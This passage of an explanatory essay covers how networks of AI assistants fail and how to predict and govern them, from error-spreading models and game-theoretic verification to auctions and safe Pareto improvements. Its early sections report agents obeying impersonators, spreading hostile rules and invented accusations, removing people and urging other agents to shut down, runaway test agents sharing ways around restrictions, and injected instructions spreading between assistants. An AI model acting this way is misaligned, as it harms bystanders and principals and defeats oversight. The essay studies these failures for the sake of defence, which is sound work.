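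Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the agents lacking a reliable model of whom they serve and whom their actions affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently or most recently. An owner's instruction, a stranger's message and a web page all reach a language model as text, and nothing in the text proves where it came from. Verified identities would make impersonation harder, but they wouldn't have stopped Jarvis from forwarding the email.

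### What the agents passed to one another

Useful knowledge and hostile instructions spread between agents in similar ways. An agent called Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first method failed on Mira's computer, so the two compared their set-ups until they found a method that worked.

In a worse case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that he could keep editing. Ash refused about half of the instructions he added, but gave in whenever he reworded them. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the rules to Jarvis without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible route to a second agent.

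False accusations spread too. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the story to all its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking her about it. After Ash boasted online about the deleted secret, an agent outside the laboratory put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the password's owner had asked for the deletion.

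The agents sometimes protected one another. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira agreed to it. When both posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was following a pattern, and Mira promised to refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

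Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner, who said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the account that the email said was stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on that same account. If the email had been genuine, both would have wrongly rejected it.

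These cases show that such failures can happen in a running system, but not how often. The researchers could rephrase a request until it worked, and they didn't record every failed attempt. They had also given the agents unusually wide powers and let outsiders write to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. The successful defences are equally hard to generalise from, because several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one managed it.

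Ash's owner once shut down another agent because it and Ash seemed to be answering each other endlessly on their own, then discovered that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers told the agents to reply to each other, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it.

### The reproduction number

Whether a problem stays small depends on how many more assistants each affected one passes it to, on average. Epidemiologists call this the *reproduction number*, R. The table starts with 100 affected assistants and covers five steps, assuming most others are still unaffected.

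| Step | Newly affected, R = 0.8 | Newly affected, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 150 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 3 | 51 | 338 |
| 4 | 41 | 506 |
| 5 | 33 | 759 |
| Total | 369 | 2,078 |

If R is 0.8, the total never exceeds 500, but if R is 1.5, it keeps growing until unaffected assistants start to run out.

An honest mistake can spread from one assistant to another. Suppose Tom's assistant misreads an old notice and tells Ruth's that the Anchor has closed. Ruth's assistant stores the claim without its source and repeats it to Lena's. When Omar's assistant asks around, it hears the same claim from all three and treats it as confirmed. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such cascades mainly to agents building on what others tell them, taking repetition as support, and storing claims that nobody has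 checked.

In simple cases, R is the number of contacts in a given period times the chance that each contact passes the problem on times how long an assistant stays affected. If an assistant tells five others a week that the Anchor has closed, each has a one in ten chance of believing it, and the mistake lasts three weeks, R is 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. If the assistants check their stored facts after 11 days, R falls to about 0.8. Requiring a source for each claim would lower the chance of passing it on, and sending fewer unprompted messages would reduce contacts. A long memory raises R unless somebody corrects it.

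Slow correction can leave most agents affected by a hostile instruction. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, considers agents that each contact five others per round and have a 40 percent chance of passing the instruction to each one, so each affects two others per round on average. If operators clean up 5 percent of the affected agents per round, the affected share eventually settles at about 95 percent, and even if they clean up half, it settles at about 37 percent. Both figures are projections that assume every agent has the same number of contacts.

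Some assistants will have far more contacts than others, so an average can hide large differences between them. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash formed their own network. False information spread further when it came from influential agents, while true information had the advantage when agents' influence matched their ability. Correcting a restaurant's assistant, which talks to hundreds of diners, would therefore do more good than correcting Ruth's.

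### Deliberate attacks and ordinary use

The highest figures for spread come from attacks that researchers designed. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants belonged to different people and never contacted one another, but their users exchanged documents and asked the assistants to read them and write new ones. In the larger simulations, a hostile instruction in one document reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight handovers. The researchers had refined the attack for each model through repeated trials. It also depended on an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing connections would have blocked it.

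An assistant can adopt a harmful plan even when no attacker is involved. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between starting a harmful plan and adopting someone else's. The four model set-ups tested took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent when they took over unfinished work that already included the prohibited plan. An agent that looks safe when tested alone may therefore pass on a harmful plan. The study used only 20 scenarios, and the researchers wrote the harmful plans into the unfinished work themselves, so they haven't shown that such a plan can start and spread on its own.

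OpenAI's runaway test agents come closer to such a chain. Wu and colleagues recount that about 1,200 of them used the message board that METR reported, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the German wiki, agents exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody has established how the agents first found the board. If they found it separately or through a shared clue, the number of participants would overstate how much they recruited one another. The agents also had no principals whose secrets they had to keep from one another.

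Most of the evidence about assistants that serve different people in daily life is anecdotal, like the request for the Netflix code. A company that runs every assistant on a network could trace how a false claim spread and correct every copy. This is harder when the assistants come from different makers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The maker of Ruth's assistant can delete the false claim about the Anchor, but if Tom's assistant still has it, Tom's may repeat it to Ruth's the next day.

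## How researchers try to predict what a group of assistants will do

By the time somebody traces a false claim about the Anchor back to Tom's assistant, many people may already have eaten elsewhere, so it would be better to know how a network of assistants is likely to behave before it opens. Researchers have two main ways to predict this. They can describe the system exactly and prove what can happen in it, or they can build a simulation, run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

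A proof covers every possible course of events, including those nobody thought of, but it needs an exact and fairly small description of the system. A simulation can include thousands of agents and much untidy detail, but it covers only the runs actually carried out. If 100 runs pass without a crash, for example, the risk could still be 3 percent per run, because a system with that risk completes 100 runs without a crash about one time in twenty.

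### Always and eventually

*Model checking* is the most successful automatic method of proof for software. An engineer describes a program as a set of states and the steps between them. A restaurant's booking program, for example, might have three states, in which a table is free, requested or taken. A program called a model checker then examines every path through these states. Some paths never end, but the check can still finish because the number of states is finite.

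The engineer also has to write down the property to check, usually in a temporal logic, which is a notation for statements about time. In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". In Najib's examples, "G not crash" means that a plane never crashes, and "F not jet-lagged" means that a traveller's jet lag will end at some point.

The order of the two operators matters when they are combined. "G F open" means a restaurant will always open again, however often it closes. "F G open" means that one day it will open and never close again. A common requirement for software is G (request → F reply), which means every request eventually gets a reply. It sets no deadline, so a reply after a hundred years would satisfy it.

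If the property fails, the model checker usually produces a path on which it fails. For example, the booking program might lose a request that arrives while the program is restarting. The engineer can then fix that fault and run the check again.

### What holds in equilibrium

This method assumes that somebody can state what the whole system is supposed to do. The owner of a booking program can, but when four assistants act for four different principals, nobody is in a position to do so. Najib remarks that it makes no sense to ask whether the internet is "correct".

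Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, propose asking what will happen if each agent pursues its own goal as well as it can. They give the example of eBay, where every auction has a deadline and many bidders wait until the last moment. An ordinary model checker would treat last-moment bidding as one of many possible behaviors, along with bidding at random. Predicting that people will bid at the last moment requires taking their interests into account.

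Rational verification adds each agent's goal to the description of the system and considers only what happens in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A property passes *E-Nash* if it holds in at least one equilibrium, and *A-Nash* if it holds in every one.

Suppose a popular restaurant releases one table each morning, and two assistants, A and B, may request it. If only one asks, it gets the table. If both ask, neither does. Each principal wants a table infinitely often, meaning that however many they have had, there is always another to come. A's goal is then

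G F (A asks and B does not),

and B's is the same with the letters exchanged. The table shows four pairs of strategies.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | Who keeps getting tables | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on odd days | Ask on even days | Both | Yes |
| Ask every day | Ask every day | Neither | Yes |
| Ask every day | Never ask | Only A | Yes |
| Ask on even days | Ask on even days | Neither | No |

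Taking turns is an equilibrium because both principals get what they want. Both asking every day is also an equilibrium, although neither ever gets a table. If A alone starts skipping days, B still asks on the days when A does, so A gains nothing. The last row is not an equilibrium because A could switch to odd days, when B is waiting, and succeed every time.

Wooldridge and colleagues use an equivalent example, in which two computers exchange files. They state that in every equilibrium either both computers reach their goals or neither does, but the outcome in the third row, where only one does, also fits their definition of an equilibrium.

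So the property "both assistants keep getting tables" passes E-Nash but fails A-Nash. Once the assistants are taking turns, neither has a reason to stop. But if both start by asking every day, they may never begin taking turns, even though each is responding sensibly to the other.

Now suppose the restaurant changes its rule so that when both assistants ask, the table goes to whichever has waited longer since its last success. An assistant that asks every day then gets a table at least every second day, whatever the other does. An assistant left without tables would gain by asking daily, so this can't happen in any equilibrium, and the property passes A-Nash. An ordinary model checker would still reject the property because one assistant never asks on some paths. Rational verification leaves out those paths, since no assistant that wants a table has a reason to follow them.

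A program can't try every strategy, because there are infinitely many. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut. If an agent fails to reach its goal in an equilibrium, the others must be able to punish any change of strategy by still keeping it from that goal. For each agent, the program finds the set of states from which the others, acting together, can do this. It then looks for a path on which no failing agent could leave its set of states by changing its own action.

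Under the restaurant's old rule, A can always block B by asking every day, so some equilibria leave B with nothing. Neither can block the other under the new rule. By the same logic, the threat of a price war kept prices high among the sellers' assistants by making undercutting unprofitable.

### The cost of checking, and the EVE tool

For goals and properties in general LTL, rational verification is *2EXPTIME-complete*. Roughly, this means the time needed can grow as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the description. At a billion steps a second, a problem with n = 5 would take about four seconds and one with n = 6 about 585 years. Some cases are much easier, but no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case.

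Simpler goals reduce the cost. Gutierrez and colleagues study a part of LTL called *GR(1)*, whose formulas have the form

(G F p₁ and G F p₂ and …) → (G F q₁ and G F q₂ and …).

In words, if certain conditions keep recurring, certain results do too. For example, if restaurants keep releasing tables, Ruth keeps getting one. The goals of A and B also have this form, with no conditions before the arrow. The table shows how much computation an E-Nash check takes.

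| Agents' goals | Property to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| General LTL | General LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | General LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Long-run average | General LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A PSPACE problem needs memory that grows only moderately with the size of the description, though solving it may still take a long time. Ordinary model checking with LTL is also in PSPACE, so for GR(1) goals, considering the agents' interests doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

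A long-run average describes what many principals want better than "infinitely often" does. An assistant that books one table a year for ever books infinitely many tables, but it averages only about 0.003 a day. If two assistants take turns booking one table a day, each averages 0.5.

The polynomial result is less helpful for large populations than it looks, because it assumes a fixed number of agents. Each added agent also multiplies the number of joint states. If each assistant can be in four states, 10 assistants have about a million joint states and 30 have more than a quintillion.

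Researchers have built several tools for such checks. An early one, EAGLE, could only test whether strategies the user supplied formed an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues developed the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which can find equilibria itself. The user describes each agent by the yes-or-no variables it controls and the rules for changing them, such as "if no request is open, the agent may make one". The user also adds a goal for each agent and a property to check, both in LTL.

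EVE can determine whether the system has any equilibria and whether the property holds in some or all of them. It can also construct a strategy for each agent. For A and B, it could produce a pair of strategies for taking turns, which the restaurant might then publish as a recommendation.

To do this, EVE converts the problem into a set of *parity games*, in which two players move a token around a graph of numbered points. One player wins if the smallest number that the token visits infinitely often is even, and otherwise the other wins. EVE uses these games to check whether an agent can reach its goal when all the others try to block it. Computer scientists have studied parity games for decades and have fast programs for solving them, but the games that EVE constructs can be enormous.

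### When a proof is a poor prediction

A proof applies only to the system described. EVE assumes that every agent can see the full state of the system, but Ruth's assistant can't see Tom's calendar. When more than two agents have only partial information, the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. EVE also allows no randomness in agents' strategies, so it can't represent an assistant that tosses a coin to avoid a crowd.

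Real agents may not play an equilibrium. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a thesis on how hard equilibria are to compute, Brice (2025) warns that when people have to guess one another's choices, neither experiments nor proofs guarantee that their strategies will form an equilibrium. Brice also asks whether it is reasonable to call a system safe if its guarantee covers only equilibrium behaviour. A faulty assistant, or one whose owner wants to cause trouble, may not behave that way.

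Brice is more confident in game theory as a way to design rules for agents. This seems right for A and B. If the restaurant tells them to take turns, the proof gives a good reason to expect them to continue, but not to expect that they would have started on their own. Assistants built on language models sometimes abandon a plan they have just agreed on, and even much simpler programs can keep learning without ever settling on a strategy.

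The goals in the model may be wrong too. Brice writes about agents with well-defined objectives, but Ruth gave her assistant one sentence about a dinner that shouldn't be too expensive. To check the system, somebody has to turn that sentence into a formula and guess the goals of the other three. Small errors can change the result. For example, few principals would think to mention that each request takes a little effort. But if A and B want to avoid that effort, asking every day is no longer an equilibrium, because an assistant that never succeeds would do better to give up.

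An A-Nash check also passes whenever a system has no equilibrium, because any statement about all its equilibria is then true. Brice calls this "the temptation of chaos". For example, the man and his former girlfriend choosing between parties have no equilibrium if each must settle on one choice, so "in every equilibrium, both guests go to the moon" passes the check. Users should therefore first check that an equilibrium exists. If none does, Brice proposes testing the property against behaviour that is as close to rational as possible, where the most any agent could gain by changing its strategy is as small as the game allows.

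The difficulty may disappear if the situation repeats. Najib gives a version in which the two guests choose a party again and again, and each only needs to get their way infinitely often. If one always goes to the same party and the other alternates, both are satisfied.

The result also depends on which kind of equilibrium the researcher chooses. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no individual or group can gain by changing strategy. This excludes the case where A and B both ask every day, because they could both gain by taking turns. Whether it excludes the lopsided case depends on whether every member of the group must gain, and Brice notes that some definitions require only one to. If A gave B some of the days, B would gain, but A would still get infinitely many tables and so gain nothing. A researcher who knows that the assistants can make binding agreements has a reason to use the stronger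 concept. If their promises are unreliable, the ordinary Nash equilibrium is safer.

### Simulating a crash that spreads

A proof can show that taking turns and asking every day are both stable, but not which one a real pair of assistants would end up doing. To find that out, someone has to run the assistants or a good imitation of them. In an *agent-based simulation*, researchers program many agents, let them react to one another and observe how the group behaves.

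Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, used this method to study how a sudden fall in one share's price can spread to others. Earlier simulations of the 2010 Flash Crash mostly covered a single market. Models of contagion between investment funds covered many shares, but usually assumed a simple formula for how far a sale lowers the price. Their model combined the two approaches, with prices set by individual orders to buy and sell.

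The full model has nearly 11,000 traders for each share, in groups based on records of trading on 6 May 2010. On average, the 6,500 small investors each act about once every two hours, and the 16 high-frequency traders each act about three times a second. All the traders follow simple rules, and none of them learn or forecast. To save computing time, most runs used 1/32 as many traders, after tests at a larger scale gave similar measures of risk.

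The model also has up to 195 funds, which borrow from a bank to buy shares. The bank watches each fund's *leverage*, here the ratio of borrowed money to the fund's own capital. At time t this is

leverage = value of the fund's shares / remaining capital − 1.

Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own, borrows $9 million and buys shares worth $10 million. Its leverage is 9. If the shares fall by 2 percent, they are worth $9.8 million and the fund's capital shrinks to $0.8 million, so its leverage rises to 11.25. If the bank lets leverage rise by no more than a fifth, it makes a *margin call*, and the fund has to sell. To bring its leverage back to 9, the fund must sell shares worth $1.8 million, about 18 percent of what it originally bought, even if its sales don't lower the price any further.

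The fund sells some of everything it owns, including shares whose prices hadn't fallen. This can lower the prices of those shares, reducing the capital of every other fund that holds them and possibly triggering more margin calls. Each fund in the model sells because its bank requires it to, with no intent to harm the others.

Each run covers about an hour and a half of trading. A fifth of the way through, a forced seller starts dumping one stock. Paulin and colleagues counted a flash crash whenever a stock fell by more than 5 percent within five minutes, and contagion whenever more than 5 percent of the funds lost all their capital. They repeated the runs with different random events, up to 100 times for each setting.

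With a single share, crashes became more likely when the forced seller placed larger or more frequent orders. For any given interval between orders, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size. In the model, two sellers with the same order size and pace have the same effect as one seller trading twice as often. Two sellers that are each safe alone could therefore be dangerous together, and testing them separately would not reveal the danger.

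With many shares and funds, the risk depended strongly on how the traders behaved, how the funds managed their borrowing and which shares they had in common. When funds' holdings overlapped heavily, spreading each fund's money over more shares sometimes made trouble travel faster and sometimes slower. Surprisingly, greater overlap sometimes made the system more stable, possibly because funds that all hold the same few shares have no others to sell, so trouble can't reach the rest of the market.

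Paulin and colleagues also measured the time available for regulators to step in while a crash was spreading. Their results suggest that taking precautions would work better than reacting once a crash has begun.

### Populations of language models

Because these traders are simple, the simulation is easier to interpret: a researcher can change one rule and see whether crashes become rarer. But no fixed list of rules covers everything an assistant might do when another assistant sends it an unexpected message, so simulations such as Magentic Marketplace use a language model as each agent. The researcher then no longer knows the agents' rules, and the results may depend on the model and the wording of its instructions.

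*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a society that researchers can study in its own right.

- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even when they conflict with those of other agents or the platform. The goals may be identical, as when every trader wants to make a profit. A team of coding agents with one shared task doesn't qualify.
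- **Rules and governance.** The agents act within a common structure that determines what they may do and see, how disputes are settled and what happens to those who break the rules. Agents that merely run into one another on the open internet lack this.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make most of the decisions themselves, though their users may set the goals.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents deal with one another over a long period. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A chatbot with a billion users doesn't qualify either, because its conversations don't affect one another.

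Lee and colleagues think that no existing system fully has all four. They note that a simulation by Piao and colleagues had 10,000 agents and reproduced political polarisation, but the agents had cooperative goals and rules fixed by the designers. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' naming game were nearly identical and chose between very few options.

The freight market of Ezaki and colleagues does fairly well by the same standard. It had only 50 firms, but they had different priorities, shared one platform's rules and dealt with the same truck companies for a month. Moltbook has far more agents, but its size matters less because so few of them reply to one another.

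The autonomy requirement is debatable. Lee and colleagues exclude trading programs that carry out fixed strategies because, in their view, these form a society of the firms that run them, not of the agents. But such programs helped cause the Flash Crash, so anyone who wants to predict harm has to study them, whatever the group is called. The four properties are more useful as a list of what a simulation may have left out. For example, a simulated market in which every agent shares one goal can't show what happens when principals disagree.

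Including all four properties also makes experiments harder to run and interpret. Strict rules may leave the agents too little freedom to do anything unexpected. A very complex simulation may produce an interesting result that nobody can trace to a cause. Lee and colleagues add that a method of taking turns may work for a few agents but fail for many if some learn to flood the channel with messages to get in first. They recommend making each property adjustable, for example by setting how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it, so that researchers can vary one property while holding the others steady.

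### Comparing simulations with real behaviour

A simulation could have all four properties and still make wrong predictions. The obvious test is to compare it with events outside the computer.

Paulin and colleagues did this with a version of their model containing one share and one fund. It reproduced several known features of real markets. Very large price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods tended to last. When they set the forced seller to behave like the one in 2010, the price dropped sharply and recovered, much as it had in the real crash. Real prices stayed turbulent for some time afterward, though, while the simulated traders went back to normal once the selling stopped.

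The comparison also helped improve the model. In an earlier version by other researchers, every order had to be within ten price steps of the best current offer, and simulated crashes were too gradual. Paulin and colleagues let small traders place orders up to 1,000 steps away. The simulated price then fell more steeply, as the real price had in 2010.

This is good evidence that the model captures something about how orders turn into crashes. It is weaker evidence for the results about contagion, because a test with one fund can't show whether the model correctly reproduces how trouble spreads between funds. The test also isn't fully independent, because the traders were designed using records from 6 May 2010. The model should therefore be expected to resemble that day's crash, and a different crash would be a harder test.

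The German wiki is one of the few cases where researchers can directly compare a simulated population of language models with a real one. De Marzo and colleagues checked their simulation against a complete record of the agents' edits. The two matched well, but a simulation with different rules might produce the same totals. Researchers have no such record for the simulated markets of restaurants, truck companies and rival sellers, because real markets in which assistants deal mainly with one another hardly exist yet.

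A harder test would be to predict the effect of a change before it happens. For example, a simulation that had predicted how Moltbook's agents would react to its new posting limits would deserve more trust than one that only reproduced the distribution of comments. Companies that run assistants could arrange such tests by trying a new rule in a simulation, publishing the forecast, and then introducing the rule for some of their users.

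A simulation that passes a test can later become inaccurate, because a model update can change what assistants buy, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simulation built on the preview version could have gone from matching real purchases closely to being wrong about them within a week.

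## Rules and designs for stable and fair interaction

When a forecast shows that a group of assistants will behave badly, somebody has to change the rules they interact under, the assistants themselves, or the institutions around them. In the restaurant game, changing the rules is enough. Both assistants held tables everywhere because this was worth 1 more than booking a single table, whatever the other assistant did. Suppose the restaurants start keeping a deposit for every cancelled table, so that holding tables everywhere costs 1.5.

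If B books one table, A now gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by holding many. If B holds many, A gets 1 by booking one table and 0.5 by holding many. Booking one table is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so each books one table and gets 3. One drawback is that a diner who cancels because of flu also loses the deposit.

*Mechanism design* is the study of choosing rules so that agents pursuing their own goals produce the result the designer wants. It has a large literature, but Dignum and Dignum (2025) judge in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that developers of AI agents rarely apply it.

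### An auction that rewards honest bids

Suppose the Anchor has one table left on New Year's Eve. The table is worth £40 to Omar, £65 to Lena and £90 to Tom, and each person's assistant sends a sealed bid. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If each assistant bids what the table is worth to its user, Tom gets it for £65 and is £25 better off.

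Tom's assistant can't improve on this. A bid of £70 would win at the same price, and a bid of £60 would lose the table. Lena's assistant could win by bidding £100, but she would then pay £90 for something worth £65 to her. An honest bid is each assistant's best choice whatever the others do, so it no longer matters how well an assistant haggles or guesses other people's limits. The assistant still has to know what the table is worth to its principal. The main weakness of the book-trading assistants in Project Swap was that they lacked this kind of knowledge.

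The rule depends on an honest auctioneer. A restaurant that can read the bids could invent one of £89 and charge Tom almost his full £90. Bidders can cheat too. If Lena's assistant agrees to stay out, Tom pays only £40. The table also goes to whoever will pay most, which may depend more on how much money they have than on how much they want to be there.

### Checking messages as they are sent

Most dealings between assistants are conversations, and ordinary language is often ambiguous. Dignum and Dignum give the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor and asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. If the host's assistant doesn't know, it might ask the visitor and mention who wanted to find out. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me".

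Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose adding a program to A2A, the protocol that carries messages between assistants from different makers. The program checks each message before delivery. If an offer allocates more than exists or would move the deadline, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If an offer is allowed but odd, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous offer, the program adds a note and passes it on.

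In the main example, two assistants divide 100 units of each of two goods. One assistant values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400 points together. If they split both goods equally, they earn 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. The table shows the results of 30 negotiations in each condition.

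| Model and condition | Reached agreement | Share of the best joint result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format and checks | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
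| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format and checks | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The last two columns cover only the negotiations that ended in agreement. The first figure for agreement is too low. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three negotiations counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed, so the true rate was about 97 percent.

The fixed format helped Llama 4 Scout find better deals, but the checks hardly changed the average result for either model. They did make the smaller model's results more consistent. Llama 4 Scout's results also varied less, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Both are modest models, and in the main example the smaller one did little better than an equal split.

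Albayaydh and Zhao also ran second-price auctions with bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 times. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so once in 30 auctions and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. These errors were harmless because the next bidder's value was only 65, and a platform that checked only who won would have missed them. Against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have lost a worthwhile purchase, and against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have meant paying 95 for an item worth 90.

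In a third test, three assistants had to divide five tasks among themselves, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. The researchers partly blame their own set-up, so the result is weak evidence about checking.

Checks of this kind catch broken rules but not bad judgement. A correctly formatted offer can still give away Ruth's lowest price. The checks also let whoever runs the checking program read both sides' messages.

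### Batches and pauses

Sealed bids also remove the reward for speed, because a bid that arrives first has no advantage over one that arrives just before the deadline. A platform could similarly counter first-proposal bias, the habit of accepting whichever offer comes first, by collecting restaurants' proposals for a minute and then delivering them together in random order. A restaurant that took 40 seconds to check its kitchen could then compete with one that answered instantly.

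Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges in 2015. They studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index. As traders spent heavily on speed, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from being first to exploit one hardly changed.

Batching has a drawback for assistants that it doesn't have for share trading. If a thousand assistants receive the same list at noon, they all choose at once, and none can see what the others are choosing. The freight assistants did better when they chose in turn and could see the remaining capacity. A platform that batches offers should therefore also allocate the places, for example by letting each assistant rank several restaurants and then assigning tables to the assistants in random order.

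Circuit breakers automatically pause activity to interrupt feedback loops, as the five-second stop in E-mini trading did in 2010. Reid and colleagues recommend them for markets of agents, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. The delays would give companies and regulators more time to respond.

In the town with two restaurants, however, such a delay could cause the swings it is meant to prevent. Suppose the strength of response, k, is 2, assistants reconsider once an hour, and their information is an hour old. The critical delay is 1.2 hours, so bookings are stable. If every change is delayed by half an hour, the assistants are in effect acting on information that is an hour and a half old, and the swings grow. If each assistant instead reconsiders once every two hours, the critical delay rises to 2.4 hours. Limiting how often assistants may change their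 bookings is therefore safer here than delaying each change.

### Training assistants to deal with other people's

No set of rules covers everything assistants might write to each other, so stable and fair interaction depends in large part on how they behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear answer, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with goals of their own. Training an assistant to deal with such peers would have to place it among others whose principals want different things, and score it on what it leaves for them as well as what it gets.

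Project Swap gives some idea of how much a principal loses when their assistant also considers others. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that Anthropic told half of the assistants to be ruthless and the other half to try also to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless ones did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus produced a gain about six times as large. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some considerate assistants accepted a book lower on their principal's list so that everyone would get one.

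That loss is small, but the principals were colleagues swapping books they wanted to give away. People could lose much more from having a considerate assistant when two assistants are seeking the same flat for different principals. Training can also have side effects. Anthropic found that training a model to resist adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour.

### Safe Pareto improvements

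In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to assistants' instructions that leave no principal worse off. Principals can make these changes without predicting how their assistants will bargain.

Any price between £200 and £280 for Ruth's bicycle suits both sides. Her assistant can insist on £260 or give way, and the buyer's assistant can insist on £220 or give way. If both give way, they settle on £240. The table shows each principal's gain in pounds, with Ruth's first.

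| | Buyer's assistant insists | Buyer's assistant gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant insists | 0, 0 | 60, 20 |
| Ruth's assistant gives way | 20, 60 | 40, 40 |

In one equilibrium of this game, each assistant insists half the time. The sale then fails a quarter of the time, and each principal gains £30 on average.

Suppose the principals agree that if both assistants insist, a mediator will set the price at £240 and charge each side £15. Each principal then gains £25 instead of nothing. But if the assistants take this into account, each does better by insisting: its principal gains £25 rather than £20 if the other assistant insists, and £60 rather than £40 if it doesn't. Both therefore always insist, and each principal gets £25, which is less than the original average of £30.

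To avoid this, the principals tell their assistants to bargain as if the mediated sale were still worth nothing. The assistants then face the same numbers as in the table, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. Three outcomes stay the same, and each side now gains £25 where the sale would have failed. If the assistants insist half the time, the average gain rises to £36.25. However often they insist, neither principal is worse off than before.

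The method requires each side to trust the other's instructions. If Ruth's assistant secretly counts the mediated sale at its true value and always insists, while the buyer's assistant still insists half the time, her average gain rises to £42.50 and the buyer's falls to £22.50. The method also assumes that the assistants bargain the same way whenever the numbers are the same. That may not be true of language models, since small changes in wording altered the prices GPT-4 set in the experiments on collusion.

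### Identity, records and liability

Ruth has to know whose assistant is on the other side before she can check its instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a market link every agent to a principal whom the others can verify, and that each organisation sign the records of what its own agents do. A signature prevents the organisation from quietly changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

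Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it misses the correction and closes a deal above the new limit. Good records would show what went wrong, but the seller may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format, after which the principals have some time to object before the deal becomes final. This protection would make sales slower and less certain for sellers.

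*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes digital credentials for the same purpose. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller had completed its past sales, and a buyer's assistant could check the signature. An assistant can also use a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. In Project Deal, Rowan's assistant could have shown that it had enough money for the bicycle without announcing a $100 budget.

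Reputations are easy to fake if one person can create many agents that praise each other, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. The usual defence is to tie every agent to a verified human, but this requires checking official documents or, in one existing system, scanning people's irises. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Without a central authority, the practical solution is to make credentials expire quickly, which is a poor fit for an assistant that runs for months.

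When a deal goes wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the software around it, the user's request or an attack by another agent. The failure may also arise from the interaction between agents, with no single agent at fault. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, as the law treats a company. This could work for agents that share an operator or an insurance fund. It seems unlikely to work for the two booksellers on Amazon, who had no agreement and no shared funds.

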